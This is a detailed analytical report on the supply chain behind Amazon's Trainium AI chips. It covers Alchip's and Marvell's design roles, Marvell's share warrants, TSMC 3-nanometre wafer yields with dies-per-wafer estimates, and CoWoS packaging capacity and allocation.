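The customer is almost certainly Amazon, with Trainium2 as the generation Alchip missed and Trainium3 as the recovery. If so, Alchip is more likely to have worked on the chips before Trainium2, because it could only regain Amazon as a customer if it had supplied Amazon before.

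Quartr's *Alchip Technologies (3661) Q3 2025 earnings summary* (2026) attributes part of that quarter's decline to a second cause, the end of shipments of a 5-nanometre AI accelerator. Trainium2 uses a 5-nanometre node, but the accelerator probably wasn't Trainium2, because Amazon was still expanding its Trainium2 fleet at the time. Another customer's chip seems to have reached the end of its life while Alchip had no current Amazon chip to replace it.

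Alchip earned little from Trainium3 in the chip's first months. In the quarter after the chip's release, North American customers accounted for only 23% of Alchip's revenue, or about $30 million (Alchip, 2026). If Alchip counts Amazon as a North American customer, Amazon paid it at most this much in that quarter for chips and design work combined. Amazon may have had few Trainium3 chips by then, or Annapurna may have bought most of them directly.

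Alchip's shipments started later. TrendForce, citing Taiwan's Economic Daily News, reported that a major customer's chip entered mass production in May 2026. It also cited a MoneyDJ report that a North American customer's 3-nanometre accelerator would lift Alchip's revenue from the third quarter. TrendForce links this growth to AWS in its heading, but the statements it cites don't name the customer.

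Alchip's revenue and profit then set records in the third quarter of 2026, as 三立新聞網's *AI ASIC放量！「這大廠」拿下北美CSP大單 目標價上看6850元* (2026) reported after the company's investor conference in November. Earnings per share were NT$37.68, compared with NT$16.4 a year earlier and NT$69.2 for all of 2025. Shen expected the fourth quarter to be higher. He also sharply raised the 2027 forecast to growth of at least 100%, citing secured manufacturing capacity and a larger allocation of customer orders.

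### Is Amazon moving towards Anita?

Shen's mention of capacity is better evidence, because Alchip needs to secure wafers only for chips that it buys itself. If all its growth came from Mariana, Amazon would have to secure the capacity, and Alchip would have little reason to cite it as a cause of higher revenue. His explanation therefore suggests that Alchip expects to buy and sell many more finished chips in 2027, and Anita is the most obvious candidate.

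The comment about orders could mean that Amazon will buy a larger share of its Trainium3 chips through Alchip, which would be a shift from Mariana to Anita. It could also mean that Alchip is winning work from other design companies, or that one customer is becoming a larger share of Alchip's orders.

Amazon could order more Anita chips without ordering fewer Mariana chips. If it doubled its orders under both arrangements, Alchip's chip sales would double and the split between them would stay the same. Design fees could also add to growth, because Alchip expected to tape out a 2-nanometre accelerator by the end of 2026, and other customers may be starting production.

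Alchip's forecast is fairly good evidence that the number of Anita chips will rise and weak evidence that their share will. Alchip's gross margin would help to settle the question, because growth in finished chips should push it back down towards the 21% of mid-2025, or lower, while growth in design work and support fees would keep it high. But the margin covers all of Alchip's customers, so it wouldn't show how many chips Amazon gets.

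### How much of Marvell's growth comes from Amazon

Marvell is also growing quickly, but much less of its growth can be traced to Amazon. On 1 December 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $3.155 billion, up 52% from a year earlier, according to 金融界's *迈威尔科技(MRVL.US)Q3营收超31亿美元创历史新高 数据中心业务收入同比大增75%* (2026). Data-centre revenue rose by 75%, and Marvell expected it to more than double in the next quarter. That business includes switches, optical components and custom chips, so neither figure measures Trainium sales.

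In Benzinga's *Transcript* (2026) of Marvell's August earnings call, Murphy forecasts that custom chip revenue will more than double in fiscal 2028. He mentions programmes at several large cloud companies, but his prepared remarks single out a new agreement with a customer that analysts on the call identify as Google. Marvell signed the agreement on 29 July 2026, and it covers AI inference accelerators as well as storage, network and memory chips that work alongside Google's own AI processors.

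An analyst on the call put revenue from another new custom processor programme at $600 million to $700 million in fiscal 2028. The analyst said the customer was just getting started with such chips, which doesn't sound like Amazon.

The growth forecast is therefore poor evidence that Marvell kept Trainium3. The evidence that Amazon contributed to the earlier growth is stronger. Marvell's custom business doubled in fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026, according to AllMind AI's *Q4 2026 Marvell Technology Inc Earnings Call*. Amazon was then Marvell's largest customer for custom AI processors and was installing Trainium2 in large numbers. Amazon's share of the increase is still unknown.

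Remarks on the August call also give a rough upper limit on the share of Marvell's revenue that could come from Amazon's custom chips. JPMorgan's Sur put custom revenue at $5 billion to $6 billion for calendar 2027, roughly Marvell's fiscal 2028. If that is more than double the previous year's figure, custom revenue in fiscal 2027 will be below $3 billion, out of about $12 billion for the whole company. Even if Amazon bought every custom chip, they would bring in less than a quarter of Marvell's revenue that year. This estimate excludes Amazon's purchases of switches and optical parts.

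Marvell also expects to prepay its suppliers about $1 billion for capacity in fiscal 2027, which they will later deduct from the price of materials. Like Alchip with Anita, Marvell is committing its own money to get components that it will resell. But the prepayments support the whole company's growth, and Marvell doesn't say which customers' chips will use the capacity.

### The 2024 agreement and the warrants

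Marvell's best-documented link to Amazon is a five-year agreement announced on 2 December 2024, the day before Trainium2 became generally available. It covers custom AI products, Ethernet switch chips, optical modules for links between data centres, and several kinds of chip that keep signals readable over cables and circuit boards (Marvell, 2024). Marvell also agreed to use Amazon's cloud for chip-design software, which makes each company a customer of the other. The announcement gives no prices or volumes and doesn't mention Trainium.

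The "multi-generational" agreement probably did not promise Marvell the next Trainium. Trainium3 became generally available a year later, so its layout must have been well advanced or nearly finished when the two companies signed. If Alchip did that layout, Amazon was moving its main chip to Alchip at about the time it signed a long agreement with Marvell. The custom products in the agreement could include Trainium2, companion chips or designs that neither company has announced.

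Alongside the agreement, Marvell gave Amazon a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. According to Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2024), a notice to the US securities regulator, Amazon can buy up to 4,180,683 Marvell shares at $87.7706 each until December 2031. Amazon earns about 3.9 million of them through purchases up to and including 5 January 2030, with about 2.7 million tied to custom AI products and about 1.2 million to other products. The rest vested immediately or vest over time.

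The warrant works like a rebate whose size depends on Marvell's share price. If the shares traded at $206.58, for example, Amazon's profit on the full warrant would be about $497 million. The part linked to custom AI products would be worth about $320 million, so Amazon has some reason to keep buying them from Marvell. If the account by Patel and colleagues is right, this incentive wasn't enough to protect Marvell's place on Trainium3.

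A second warrant followed in December 2025, when Marvell agreed to buy Celestial AI. According to Marvell, it covers up to 1,045,171 shares, which Amazon earns by buying optical links based on Celestial's technology through 2030. The warrant is not directly connected to Trainium's design, though Amazon could use the links in Trainium servers.

Both are much smaller than the warrant Marvell issued to Google in August 2026, which covers 58,970,907 shares at $206.58 each. Buying all of them would cost Google about $12.2 billion, compared with about $367 million for Amazon's 2024 warrant. Verdict reported that most of Google's shares vest in 240 equal steps, one for each $500 million it spends on custom products. Google would need to spend $120 billion by early 2033 to earn all of those shares. It hasn't committed to spending that much, but judging by the warrants, it seems to have become the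 customer around which Marvell plans its custom business.

### Who depends on whom

Alchip depends heavily on Amazon. Missing one generation of its top customer's chips cut its annual revenue by about 40%, and Trainium3 is now probably the main reason for its recovery. Alchip's releases break down revenue by region, not by customer, so Amazon's exact share isn't known. North America's share is a poor substitute. It was 78% in 2025 even though Alchip had no Amazon chip in volume production that year, so much of that revenue must have come from other companies.

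Alchip's profit fell less than its revenue, so losing Amazon again might hurt the company less than its sales figures suggest. But design fees can't sustain profits for long if few designs reach production. Alchip receives these fees when a project passes a milestone, and BriefGlance attributes the weak revenue of early 2026 to a single postponed tape-out.

Marvell has less at stake, because it sells many other products and has Google as a large new customer. It can still lose a lot of revenue when Amazon changes its plans, and its shares fell in December 2025 as investors worried about that possibility.

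Amazon depends heavily on its design partners before tape-out, because a new company would need months to learn the design and Amazon could miss a chip generation. Once production is running, Amazon needs Alchip mainly for layout corrections and for the wafers that Alchip buys for Anita.

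## Wafers from TSMC

TSMC makes the wafers for Trainium, whether Annapurna or Alchip places the order. Each wafer is 300 millimetres across and, after months of processing, carries dozens of compute dies. Amazon rarely names the manufacturer. In December 2024 it announced Trainium3 as its first 3-nanometre chip, but a Taiwanese newspaper identified TSMC as the manufacturer, according to TrendForce's *Amazon’s Next-gen AI Training Chip Trainium3 to Debut by 2025* (2024).

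Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip organisation, came close to confirming this in November 2026, when he told Bloomberg that the main challenge would be getting enough supply from TSMC. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) reports the remark and Amazon's plan to start shipping Trainium systems to outside customers in late 2027.

### From N5 to N3P

Amazon probably chose N5 for Trainium2 because it was the safer node in 2023, when Amazon had to settle the chip's specification. TSMC's 3-nanometre family, N3, only began to earn revenue that year. Its first version had poor yields (too few dies worked) and cost too much for the extra density it offered. This account comes from *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, a SemiAnalysis article by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026). Nvidia also stayed with the older technology, using a refined relative of N5 for its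 Blackwell chips.

TSMC then released N3E, a cheaper version with far fewer layers that need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, the most advanced way of printing circuits. According to Patel and colleagues, N3P, a refinement of N3E, is about 5% faster for the same leakage, which is the current that flows through a transistor when it is switched off, or uses 5% to 10% less power at the same speed. Density improves by about 4%.

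These gains are small, but designers can get them with little extra work. N3P keeps N3E's design rules, the minimum sizes and spacings allowed in a layout, so circuit blocks made for N3E still work. A large AI chip also benefits more than most chips, because its signals travel along very long wires and small savings in delay or leakage add up across the die.

The improvement from N5 was much bigger. TrendForce reported that Amazon expected Trainium3 to be up to twice as fast as Trainium2 and 40% more energy-efficient. Some of that improvement comes from the chip's design.

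Trainium3 was among the first chips on N3P, along with Nvidia's Vera Rubin and part of AMD's MI450X, which meant that few earlier products had exposed the node's flaws. Defect density was improving slowly, and Patel and colleagues reported in December 2025 that leakage problems also still needed fixing and could delay products. The narrowest wires on N3P repeat at intervals of a little over 20 nanometres, close to the limit of current EUV machines. At that scale, slight errors in the connections between layers can disrupt signal timing.

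Later reports cover Trainium3's progress but not whether TSMC fixed either problem. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that Trainium3 wafers had been entering production since early that year to support a large rise in output in the second half. *AWS Trainium 3 ramp set to boost Taiwan suppliers* (Lee, 2026) reported that AWS was moving into volume production of Trainium3 servers by June, with a ramp that could last into early 2027. N3P's flaws clearly didn't stop the chip from going into production, but a company can ship in volume while discarding many dies.

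By late 2026 analysts were complaining about capacity, not defects. Outsiders can't easily separate the two, because a company with poor yields needs more wafers to get the same number of chips. One possible sign of corrective work is that AWS had recently expanded its AI chip tape-outs as of September 2026, according to supply-chain sources cited in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Monica Chen, 2026). Some of these tape-outs could be revised layouts of Trainium3 that give more good dies, but they could equally be for new products such as Trainium3SR.

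Amazon doesn't appear to have named a node for Trainium4. 黃 expects it to use TSMC's 2-nanometre process, N2. In that case it wouldn't compete for 3-nanometre wafers, but Monica Chen reports that 2-nanometre capacity is short too. AMD, for example, is already using N2 for the compute dies of its MI400.

### How many chips come from a wafer

A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit on a round wafer:

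dies per wafer ≈ πr²/A − πd/√(2A)

Here r is the wafer's radius, d its diameter and A the area of one die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Multiplying the result by e^(−AD), where D is the defect density, gives the number of good dies.

No measured area for the Trainium3 compute die seems to be public, so the example assumes 800 square millimetres. That is close to the reticle limit of about 858 square millimetres, the largest area a current EUV machine can print in one exposure. The first term is then about 88 and the second about 24, which leaves 64 whole dies. With 0.10 defects per square centimetre, about 29 of them (45%) work. With 0.06, about 40 (62%) work. Each Trainium3 chip needs two dies, so the wafer supplies enough for 14 chips in the first case and 20 in the second.

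The die may well be smaller. Patel and colleagues describe Trainium3's interposers as roughly the size of the reticle limit, and each has to hold a compute die and two HBM stacks. A stack covers very roughly 110 square millimetres, which would leave a little over 600 square millimetres for the compute die. The interposers' actual size could differ considerably from the reticle limit, so the table gives both die sizes.

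| Assumed die area | Whole dies per wafer | Good dies at 0.10 defects per cm² | Good dies at 0.06 defects per cm² | Chips per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 mm² | 64 | 29 | 40 | 14 or 20 |
| 600 mm² | 90 | 49 | 63 | 24 or 31 |

With the larger die, a million chips would take about 69,000 wafers at the higher defect density and 50,000 at the lower one. If TSMC achieved the lower density, Amazon would get 38% more chips from the same wafers. The example is at least in a realistic range, because Chiam and colleagues' figures for Google's TPU v7, a rival AI chip on a 3-nanometre node, work out to about 14 chips per wafer.

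Spare circuits make the result less sensitive to defects. Designers of large chips commonly include extra rows of memory or extra computing units, which replace any that testing finds faulty. If such repairs can fix any defect in half of the 800-square-millimetre die, only defects in the other half can ruin it. The wafer then gives about 43 good dies at the higher defect density and 50 at the lower, enough for 21 and 25 chips respectively. The benefit of the cleaner process falls from 38% to about 17%.

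The spares take up silicon and do little about leakage. A die with no broken circuits can still fail its tests because it draws too much power. Amazon can sometimes run such dies more slowly, but a large training cluster tends to run at the speed of its slowest chip.

### The competition for 3-nanometre wafers

The shortage goes back to TSMC's investment decisions. After a big increase in 2021, its yearly capital spending stayed roughly flat and even fell in 2023 and 2024, as Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* points out, although ChatGPT's release in late 2022 had set off a surge of spending by cloud companies. TSMC is now increasing its spending and plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, according to 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*, but it has to finish buildings before it can install machines in them.

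In the meantime, TSMC is getting more output from its existing factories. Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC's N3 lines to run at more than 100% of their rated capacity in the second half of 2026, partly because it was moving some production steps to other factories. They thought supply would fall short of demand for about two years. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reports from the October earnings call that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026.

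Amazon moved to N3 at the same time as most of its rivals. Nvidia uses it for Rubin, the accompanying Vera processor, and switch chips. Google uses it for its newest TPUs, and AMD for the MI350X and some of the dies in the MI400. Meta needs a smaller number of N3 wafers for its own accelerator. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek use N3 for phone chips, and Intel uses it for some PC processors. Anthropic, the most important Trainium customer, adds to the competition for N3 wafers because it also uses Google's TPUs.

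Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI chips, including the processors and network chips around them, will take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. They also estimate that smartphone chips will use 437,000 wafers in 2026. That is at most the remaining 40% or so of N3 output, so the total must be above a million wafers. Amazon is therefore a substantial customer on this node but far from the dominant one, since a million Trainium3 chips would use no more than about 6% of the total, even with the large die and the higher defect density.

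### How TSMC decides

TSMC doesn't publish a formula for dividing up its capacity. Customers forecast what they will need, but TSMC has good reason to doubt these forecasts, because in a shortage customers are tempted to ask for more than they need. 박 reports that TSMC compares cloud companies' forecasts with their capital spending, finances, data-centre construction and power supply, and that it has sent a team to the United States to inspect the sites. According to remarks quoted by Stratechery, it also checks turbines, server racks and cooling equipment.

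This probably helps Amazon, which can point to data centres it is already building and filling. *Amazon 3Q26 earnings call* (Joseph Chen, 2026) reports that AWS revenue was $46.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 39.3% from a year earlier, and links Amazon's decision to sell its chips to TSMC's capacity. The link may be that outside sales would let Amazon forecast larger orders and ask for a larger allocation.

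Customers can also commit money early through prepayments or multiyear contracts. Broadcom, which works with Google on TPUs, said in March 2026 that it had secured advanced wafers, memory and package substrates through 2028, according to BTW Media's *Broadcom and TSMC flag AI chip supply pressure*. Marvell plans to prepay suppliers $1 billion for the same purpose. Amazon can afford to prepay TSMC, but whether it has done so isn't public.

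Each AI chip also brings TSMC more revenue than a phone chip, because its die is larger and its package more complicated. AI customers can also show demand several years ahead. Chiam and colleagues say TSMC clearly favours AI customers over consumer electronics. Phone makers may also give up wafers voluntarily, because expensive memory is raising phone prices and reducing sales. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of the phone wafers went to accelerators, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more TPU v7s.

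Long relationships are harder to measure. Liu reports in *TSMC Can't Make AI Chips Fast Enough* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made five trips to Taiwan in a single year. Monica Chen's sources say that Nvidia and Apple still dominate TSMC's advanced capacity, but that Annapurna received more 3-nanometre capacity in 2026 after AWS expanded its tape-outs. This suggests that Amazon's position is improving and supports the earlier report that Annapurna buys wafers in its own name.

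A customer that cancels orders can quickly lose its production capacity at TSMC. When the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in 2025, Nvidia gave up the capacity it had booked, and TSMC used the lines for other customers. Huang later said that making new chips from scratch could take nine months, according to press reports quoted by ARPU, a business newsletter. Amazon would face a similar risk if it cut its Trainium orders and later wanted to restore them.

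Alchip gives Amazon a second route to TSMC. Morgan Stanley estimates that Alchip will help produce about a third of Trainium3 chips in 2027, up from about a fifth in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *Morgan Stanley Trims Amazon's 2027 Trainium3 Forecast to 2 Million Chips*). If these are Anita chips, Alchip's wafer allocation is becoming more important to Amazon. But the second route is useful only if TSMC treats the two companies' requests separately. TSMC knows that Amazon is the final customer and could count Alchip's wafers as part of Amazon's share.

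DeSantis's statement fits this evidence. His word alone wouldn't settle much, because an executive about to start selling chips would rather talk about short supply than weak demand. But Morgan Stanley cut its 2027 forecast for Trainium3 by 16% in late 2026, and Faisal's summary of the note cites competition for 3-nanometre capacity and shortages of components and data-centre infrastructure. TSMC also says demand exceeds what it can make. DeSantis's phrase "supply from TSMC" could include packaging as well as wafers, though Chiam and colleagues considered wafers the scarcer of the two in March 2026.

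Selling chips to outsiders will make the shortage harder to manage, since AWS can't rent out a system that Amazon has sold. Amazon also has little bargaining power with TSMC. It presses Alchip and Marvell hard on price, but TSMC earned a gross margin of 66.4% in the third quarter of 2026 and has begun to use its strong position more openly, according to supply-chain sources cited in Monica Chen's *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (2026).

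### Taiwan and Arizona

Trainium3's wafers almost certainly come from Taiwan, where TSMC makes its 3-nanometre chips. An earthquake or blockade there could stop Trainium production, even if Amazon has many suppliers for other parts.

TSMC's factories in Arizona will reduce this risk slowly. The US Commerce Department finalised a $6.6 billion award for them in November 2024, and TSMC later raised its planned US investment to $165 billion, according to eWeek's *AI Chip Bottlenecks Put Enterprise Plans Under Pressure*. The first Arizona factory makes chips on a refined version of N5, which can't be used for Trainium3. 张 reports that the second, which will add 3-nanometre capacity, is complete and receiving its equipment, and that TSMC has brought forward the start of production to the third quarter of 2027. Since wafers take months to process and then need packaging, few chips from that factory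 are likely to reach servers before 2028.

Amazon will have to compete for those wafers as well. Roth's *TSMC struggles to keep up with AI demand* reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said meeting American customers' needs from US factories could take a "very long time". Wafers from those factories will also cost more. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, has put the extra cost of chips from TSMC's US factories at as much as 20%, according to Wccftech's *AMD CEO Lisa Su says sourcing AI chips from TSMC US plants*. TSMC prices wafers by location and technology, according to 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價* (2026), so customers will probably pay at least part of the difference. Some may accept this to avoid tariffs or have a source outside Taiwan.

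Arizona's great advantage for Amazon is that its chips could keep the same layout. If TSMC runs the same version of N3P in Arizona and Taiwan, Amazon would need to test and approve chips from the new factory but not redesign them. Amazon would still depend on TSMC, and most of the new capacity will be in Taiwan. 张 reports plans for 13 more factories for advanced chips and packaging there over the next few years, against five or six abroad. The Taiwanese plans include an additional 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028. TSMC is also studying sites in Texas and discussing the use of Terafab, Elon Musk's planned chip factory, but insists on running any such plant itself.

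### Intel, Samsung and the cost of switching

Only Intel and Samsung compete with TSMC in the most advanced chipmaking, and Chiam and colleagues say TSMC has a clear technical lead over both. The shortage still makes them more attractive, because a slightly worse chip is better than none. Intel also has the backing of the US government. Samsung has won work on Tesla's AI5 and AI6 chips and has entered Nvidia's data-centre supply chain. TSMC is also developing versions of the two Tesla chips, which suggests that Tesla doesn't want to rely on Samsung alone.

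Amazon could not do the same with the finished Trainium3 layout, because a layout works only on the process it was drawn for. Samsung and Intel have different design rules, so wires and transistors that are allowed on N3P may be too close together or the wrong shape for their machines. The basic logic gates and memory cells in their libraries also differ in size, speed and power use. Alchip or another partner would have to redo the placement, wiring and all the checks.

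Amazon would also need versions of the licensed blocks for the new process, preferably ones that had already worked in silicon, because Synopsys's SerDes and the HBM interface circuits contain analogue parts tuned to one process. The package design may need changes if the connections on the die move. The redesigned chip would then need another tape-out, a new mask set and a fresh round of testing. Annapurna could keep most of its front-end code but would have to pay for nearly all of the back-end work again.

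A company that wants two foundries is therefore better off planning for both before back-end design begins. Back-end design for Trainium4 has probably begun already, since Amazon wants servers in production in the second half of 2027. A second foundry for the main compute die looks realistic only for a later generation, unless Amazon has paid for a parallel layout without disclosing it.

Making more Trainium2 chips would not require a redesign, since Amazon already has masks for N5. But each Trainium2 has half of Trainium3's 8-bit computing performance, and Nvidia still needs many wafers from the same family of nodes for Blackwell.

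Amazon could also have another foundry make only part of a chip. If a future Trainium puts its input-output circuits on a separate chiplet, as Marvell proposed for Trainium3, Samsung or Intel could make that chiplet, and Amazon could save its scarce TSMC wafers for the compute dies.

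## Packaging the chip with CoWoS

After TSMC makes the compute dies, packaging them adds weeks to production. Epoch AI, a research organisation, assumes in its supply model that a chip enters packaging about eight weeks before it ships.

### From dies to a finished package

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate", which is also the order of the steps. For the organic version that Trainium uses, TSMC builds many interposers side by side on a temporary carrier wafer, adding polymer insulation and copper wiring one layer at a time. It then places tested compute dies and memory stacks on top and connects them to the wiring with tiny solder joints called micro-bumps. Resin fills the gaps and holds everything in place.

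TSMC then removes the carrier, adds larger solder bumps to the underside and cuts the wafer into separate assemblies. These go onto the package substrate, which spreads the fine connections far enough apart for a server board. A lid or stiffening frame keeps the package flat.

Factories test the finished assembly again, because joints can crack or be misaligned even if every part worked beforehand. A failed assembly can't easily be taken apart, so a bad joint usually means throwing away a good compute die and its memory. Such losses are now small, since CoWoS yields have passed 98%, according to Monica Chen's *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026).

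### Inside the Trainium package

Trainium2 and Trainium3 both have two assemblies on one substrate, and each assembly has a compute die and two HBM stacks. In December 2024, SemiAnalysis also counted two pieces of silicon with no working circuits, which it called structural. They probably fill empty space and help keep the package flat.

The interposer needs its six copper layers mostly to connect the memory. An HBM3E stack has 1,024 data connections, so each compute die needs more than 2,000 wires for memory data alone. Patel and colleagues report that each connection on Trainium3 runs at 9.6 gigabits per second, so these wires carry about 2.5 terabytes per second to each die.

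The substrate couldn't fit that many wires in so little space. Patel and colleagues give a spacing of a few tens of micrometres for the micro-bumps and 130 to 150 micrometres for the larger bumps. At a spacing of 40 micrometres, a square millimetre holds 625 micro-bumps, compared with 44 to 59 of the larger bumps.

Each interposer also contains thousands of small silicon parts called integrated passive devices. They probably serve mainly to store charge close to the die. When many computing units start at once, demand for current rises faster than the server's power supply can respond, and the resulting dip in voltage can cause errors. Patel and colleagues say these parts also make sub-micrometre wiring possible. That is surprising for passive components, and if they do carry fine wires between chips, the package is closer to CoWoS-L than its name suggests.

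Both interposers sit on a substrate with twenty build-up layers, which are thin sheets of insulation and copper added one after another. The substrate distributes power and carries the signals between the two compute dies.

Splitting the package in two also reduces the number of parts lost to a bad joint. Suppose 2% of assemblies fail and testing catches them before they reach the substrate. About four of the 200 assemblies needed for 100 chips would fail, and Amazon would lose four compute dies and eight memory stacks. If each chip used one large interposer instead, and its size doubled the failure rate, about four whole packages would fail, and Amazon would lose eight dies and sixteen stacks.

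### CoWoS-R, CoWoS-S and CoWoS-L

TSMC's three versions of CoWoS differ mainly in the interposer. The wafer prices in the table are Epoch AI's assumptions, while the wire widths and maximum sizes are typical industry figures.

| | CoWoS-S | CoWoS-R | CoWoS-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interposer | One piece of silicon | Copper wiring in polymer | Copper and polymer, with small silicon bridges where dies meet |
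| Finest wires | Under 1 micrometre | About 2 micrometres | Under 1 micrometre, but only in the bridges |
| Size | Up to about 3.3 times the reticle limit | About one reticle for each Trainium interposer | More than 5 times the reticle limit |
| Price per wafer | $12,000 | Much cheaper than silicon, according to Patel and colleagues | $17,000 |
| Warping | Stiff, which strains the joints to the substrate | Flexible, so it absorbs some of the strain | Hard to keep flat at large sizes |

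Warping happens because the package's organic substrate expands several times as much as silicon when TSMC heats the package to melt the solder. As the package cools, the parts pull against each other. A polymer interposer can absorb some of this stress, but a large silicon one can bend or crack.

CoWoS-R is cheaper than CoWoS-S partly because its interposer doesn't require a silicon wafer with vertical holes etched through it. Amazon also saves money by keeping each interposer small. A single interposer holding both compute dies and all four memory stacks would be about twice the reticle limit, so making it in silicon would require joining several exposures.

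CoWoS-R saves Amazon a modest amount per chip. The earlier formula for dies per wafer gives about 60 reticle-sized interposers, enough for about 29 Trainium chips after a 2% loss. At Epoch AI's prices, each chip's share of the wafer would cost about $410 with CoWoS-S and $590 with CoWoS-L. Every $1,000 that CoWoS-R takes off the price of a wafer saves Amazon about $34 per chip, or $69 million on two million chips. A price increase may offset some of this saving, as TSMC is reportedly considering raising prices by 20% (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*).

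In return, Amazon accepts a slower connection between the two compute dies. The substrate has room for far fewer wires than an interposer, so each wire has to run faster and needs more complicated circuits at both ends, which use more power and add delay. Nvidia, by contrast, joins Blackwell's two dies with CoWoS-L. Their connection runs at 10 terabytes per second, fast enough for software to treat them as one processor.

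SemiAnalysis described a slight performance loss on Trainium2 when a compute die reads from memory on the other side of the package. Programmers can avoid most of this loss by keeping the data a die uses often in its own two memory stacks. This is practical for neural networks because software can split a layer's weights between the dies and exchange only the results. But it makes more work for the programmer, and a program that constantly moves data between the two sides would lose more performance.

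Trainium4 may put more strain on this design. Patel and colleagues expect it to have eight HBM4 stacks. With 2,048 data connections each, the stacks would have 16,384 in total, four times as many as Trainium3. They warn that organic interposers eventually run out of room along the edges of the dies. Amazon could split the package into more assemblies or move to CoWoS-L, a version with silicon bridges that Nvidia also uses.

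### Whether Amazon and Nvidia need the same lines

All three versions use similar machines to place chips, apply resin, cut wafers and test packages. They differ most in how TSMC makes the interposer. CoWoS-S needs equipment for etching and filling holes in silicon. CoWoS-R and CoWoS-L need equipment for copper and polymer layers, and CoWoS-L also needs steps to embed the bridges. A CoWoS-R line is therefore probably easier to convert to CoWoS-L than a CoWoS-S line is.

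Converting a line from one version of CoWoS to another still takes time. Epoch AI points to industry reports that stocks of CoWoS-S built up in mid-2025 while CoWoS-L remained in short supply because of demand for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If TSMC could have switched lines freely, it would have used the spare CoWoS-S capacity to make CoWoS-L for Nvidia. This suggests that a total for "CoWoS capacity" can hide a shortage of one version and spare capacity in another, though it doesn't show how quickly a CoWoS-R line can be converted.

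Epoch AI classifies Trainium as CoWoS-S, and SemiAnalysis described it as "CoWoS-S / R" in 2024. The later analysis by Patel and colleagues is more credible on this point because it describes the interposer's materials and layers. If Epoch AI were right, Amazon would have had an easier time than most of its competitors in mid-2025.

Amazon and Nvidia compete much more directly over new capacity. TSMC has to decide which machines to buy and what to put in each new building, and a customer with large CoWoS-L orders can influence those decisions. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Monica Chen's *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (2026). Amazon is therefore partly shielded from Nvidia's demand over a few months, but not over a year or more.

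### How much capacity there is

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so every figure below is an outside estimate. The figures up to 2025 are benchmarks that Epoch AI collected from trade publications. Sources for the later figures include Wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley* (2026), which summarizes the bank's April research, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), which draws on the Taiwanese outlet TechNews.

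| Point in time | CoWoS wafers per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 130,000 | AsiaAI.FYI, September 2026 |
| 2027 | 160,000–170,000 | Morgan Stanley, April 2026 |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 | Monica Chen, July 2026 |
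| 2028 | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI, September 2026 |

The forecasts for 2027 rose by at least 30,000 wafers a month between April and July 2026. Either TSMC sped up its plans or the suppliers who talk to reporters became more optimistic. Monica Chen attributes the higher figure to market chatter and says equipment makers were still waiting for TSMC to divide up its orders.

Extra capacity hasn't ended the CoWoS shortage. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* dataset, the biggest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) together used 98% of supply in the last quarter of 2024, 99% in the first quarter of 2025, and between 83% and 86% for the rest of 2025. In July 2026, TSMC's C.C. Wei still called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). It remained short in September, according to Monica Chen.

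### Amazon's share

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia took 58.5% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, and that Google, AMD and Amazon together took a little under 30%. By a rough calculation, Amazon's share was about 6%. Epoch AI's quarterly figures for Trainium2 add up to 1.085 million chips that year, which would take about 37,000 CoWoS wafers at 29 chips per wafer. Epoch AI puts the total supply for chips shipped in 2025 at 580,000 to 625,000 wafers.

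Amazon's share of TSMC's CoWoS capacity could shrink even as its volume grows. The two million Trainium3 chips that Morgan Stanley forecasts for 2027 would take about 69,000 wafers. If TSMC's capacity climbs steadily from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month during that year, those chips would use 3% to 4% of the year's total, not counting other Trainium chips. Nvidia's share may also fall in 2027, but Morgan Stanley expects AMD's to grow, according to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026).

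The most specific report about Alchip probably overstates its CoWoS reservation by a factor of twelve. AI Gossip (2026), an account on a brokerage site, reposted a media report in March 2026 that Alchip had reserved 60,000 CoWoS wafers per month. That would have been well over half of TSMC's CoWoS capacity at the time, and enough for about 21 million Trainium chips a year. A reservation of 60,000 wafers per year is much more plausible and would be about 5% of 2026 capacity.

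Even the lower figure would cover about 1.7 million Trainium3 chips, yet Morgan Stanley expects Alchip to help produce only about a fifth of them in 2026. Alchip may also book packaging for some Mariana chips, although Annapurna buys their components. Some of the wafers could be for other customers, since the same report says Alchip is working on packaging capacity for Microsoft's Maia chips. It also says Trainium3 could bring in 75% of Alchip's revenue in 2026.

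Marvell's bookings are harder to estimate. If it arranged the packaging of every Trainium2 made in 2025, it would have needed the 37,000 wafers calculated above. But Amazon may have bought some of that capacity itself, and Marvell also has other custom-chip customers.

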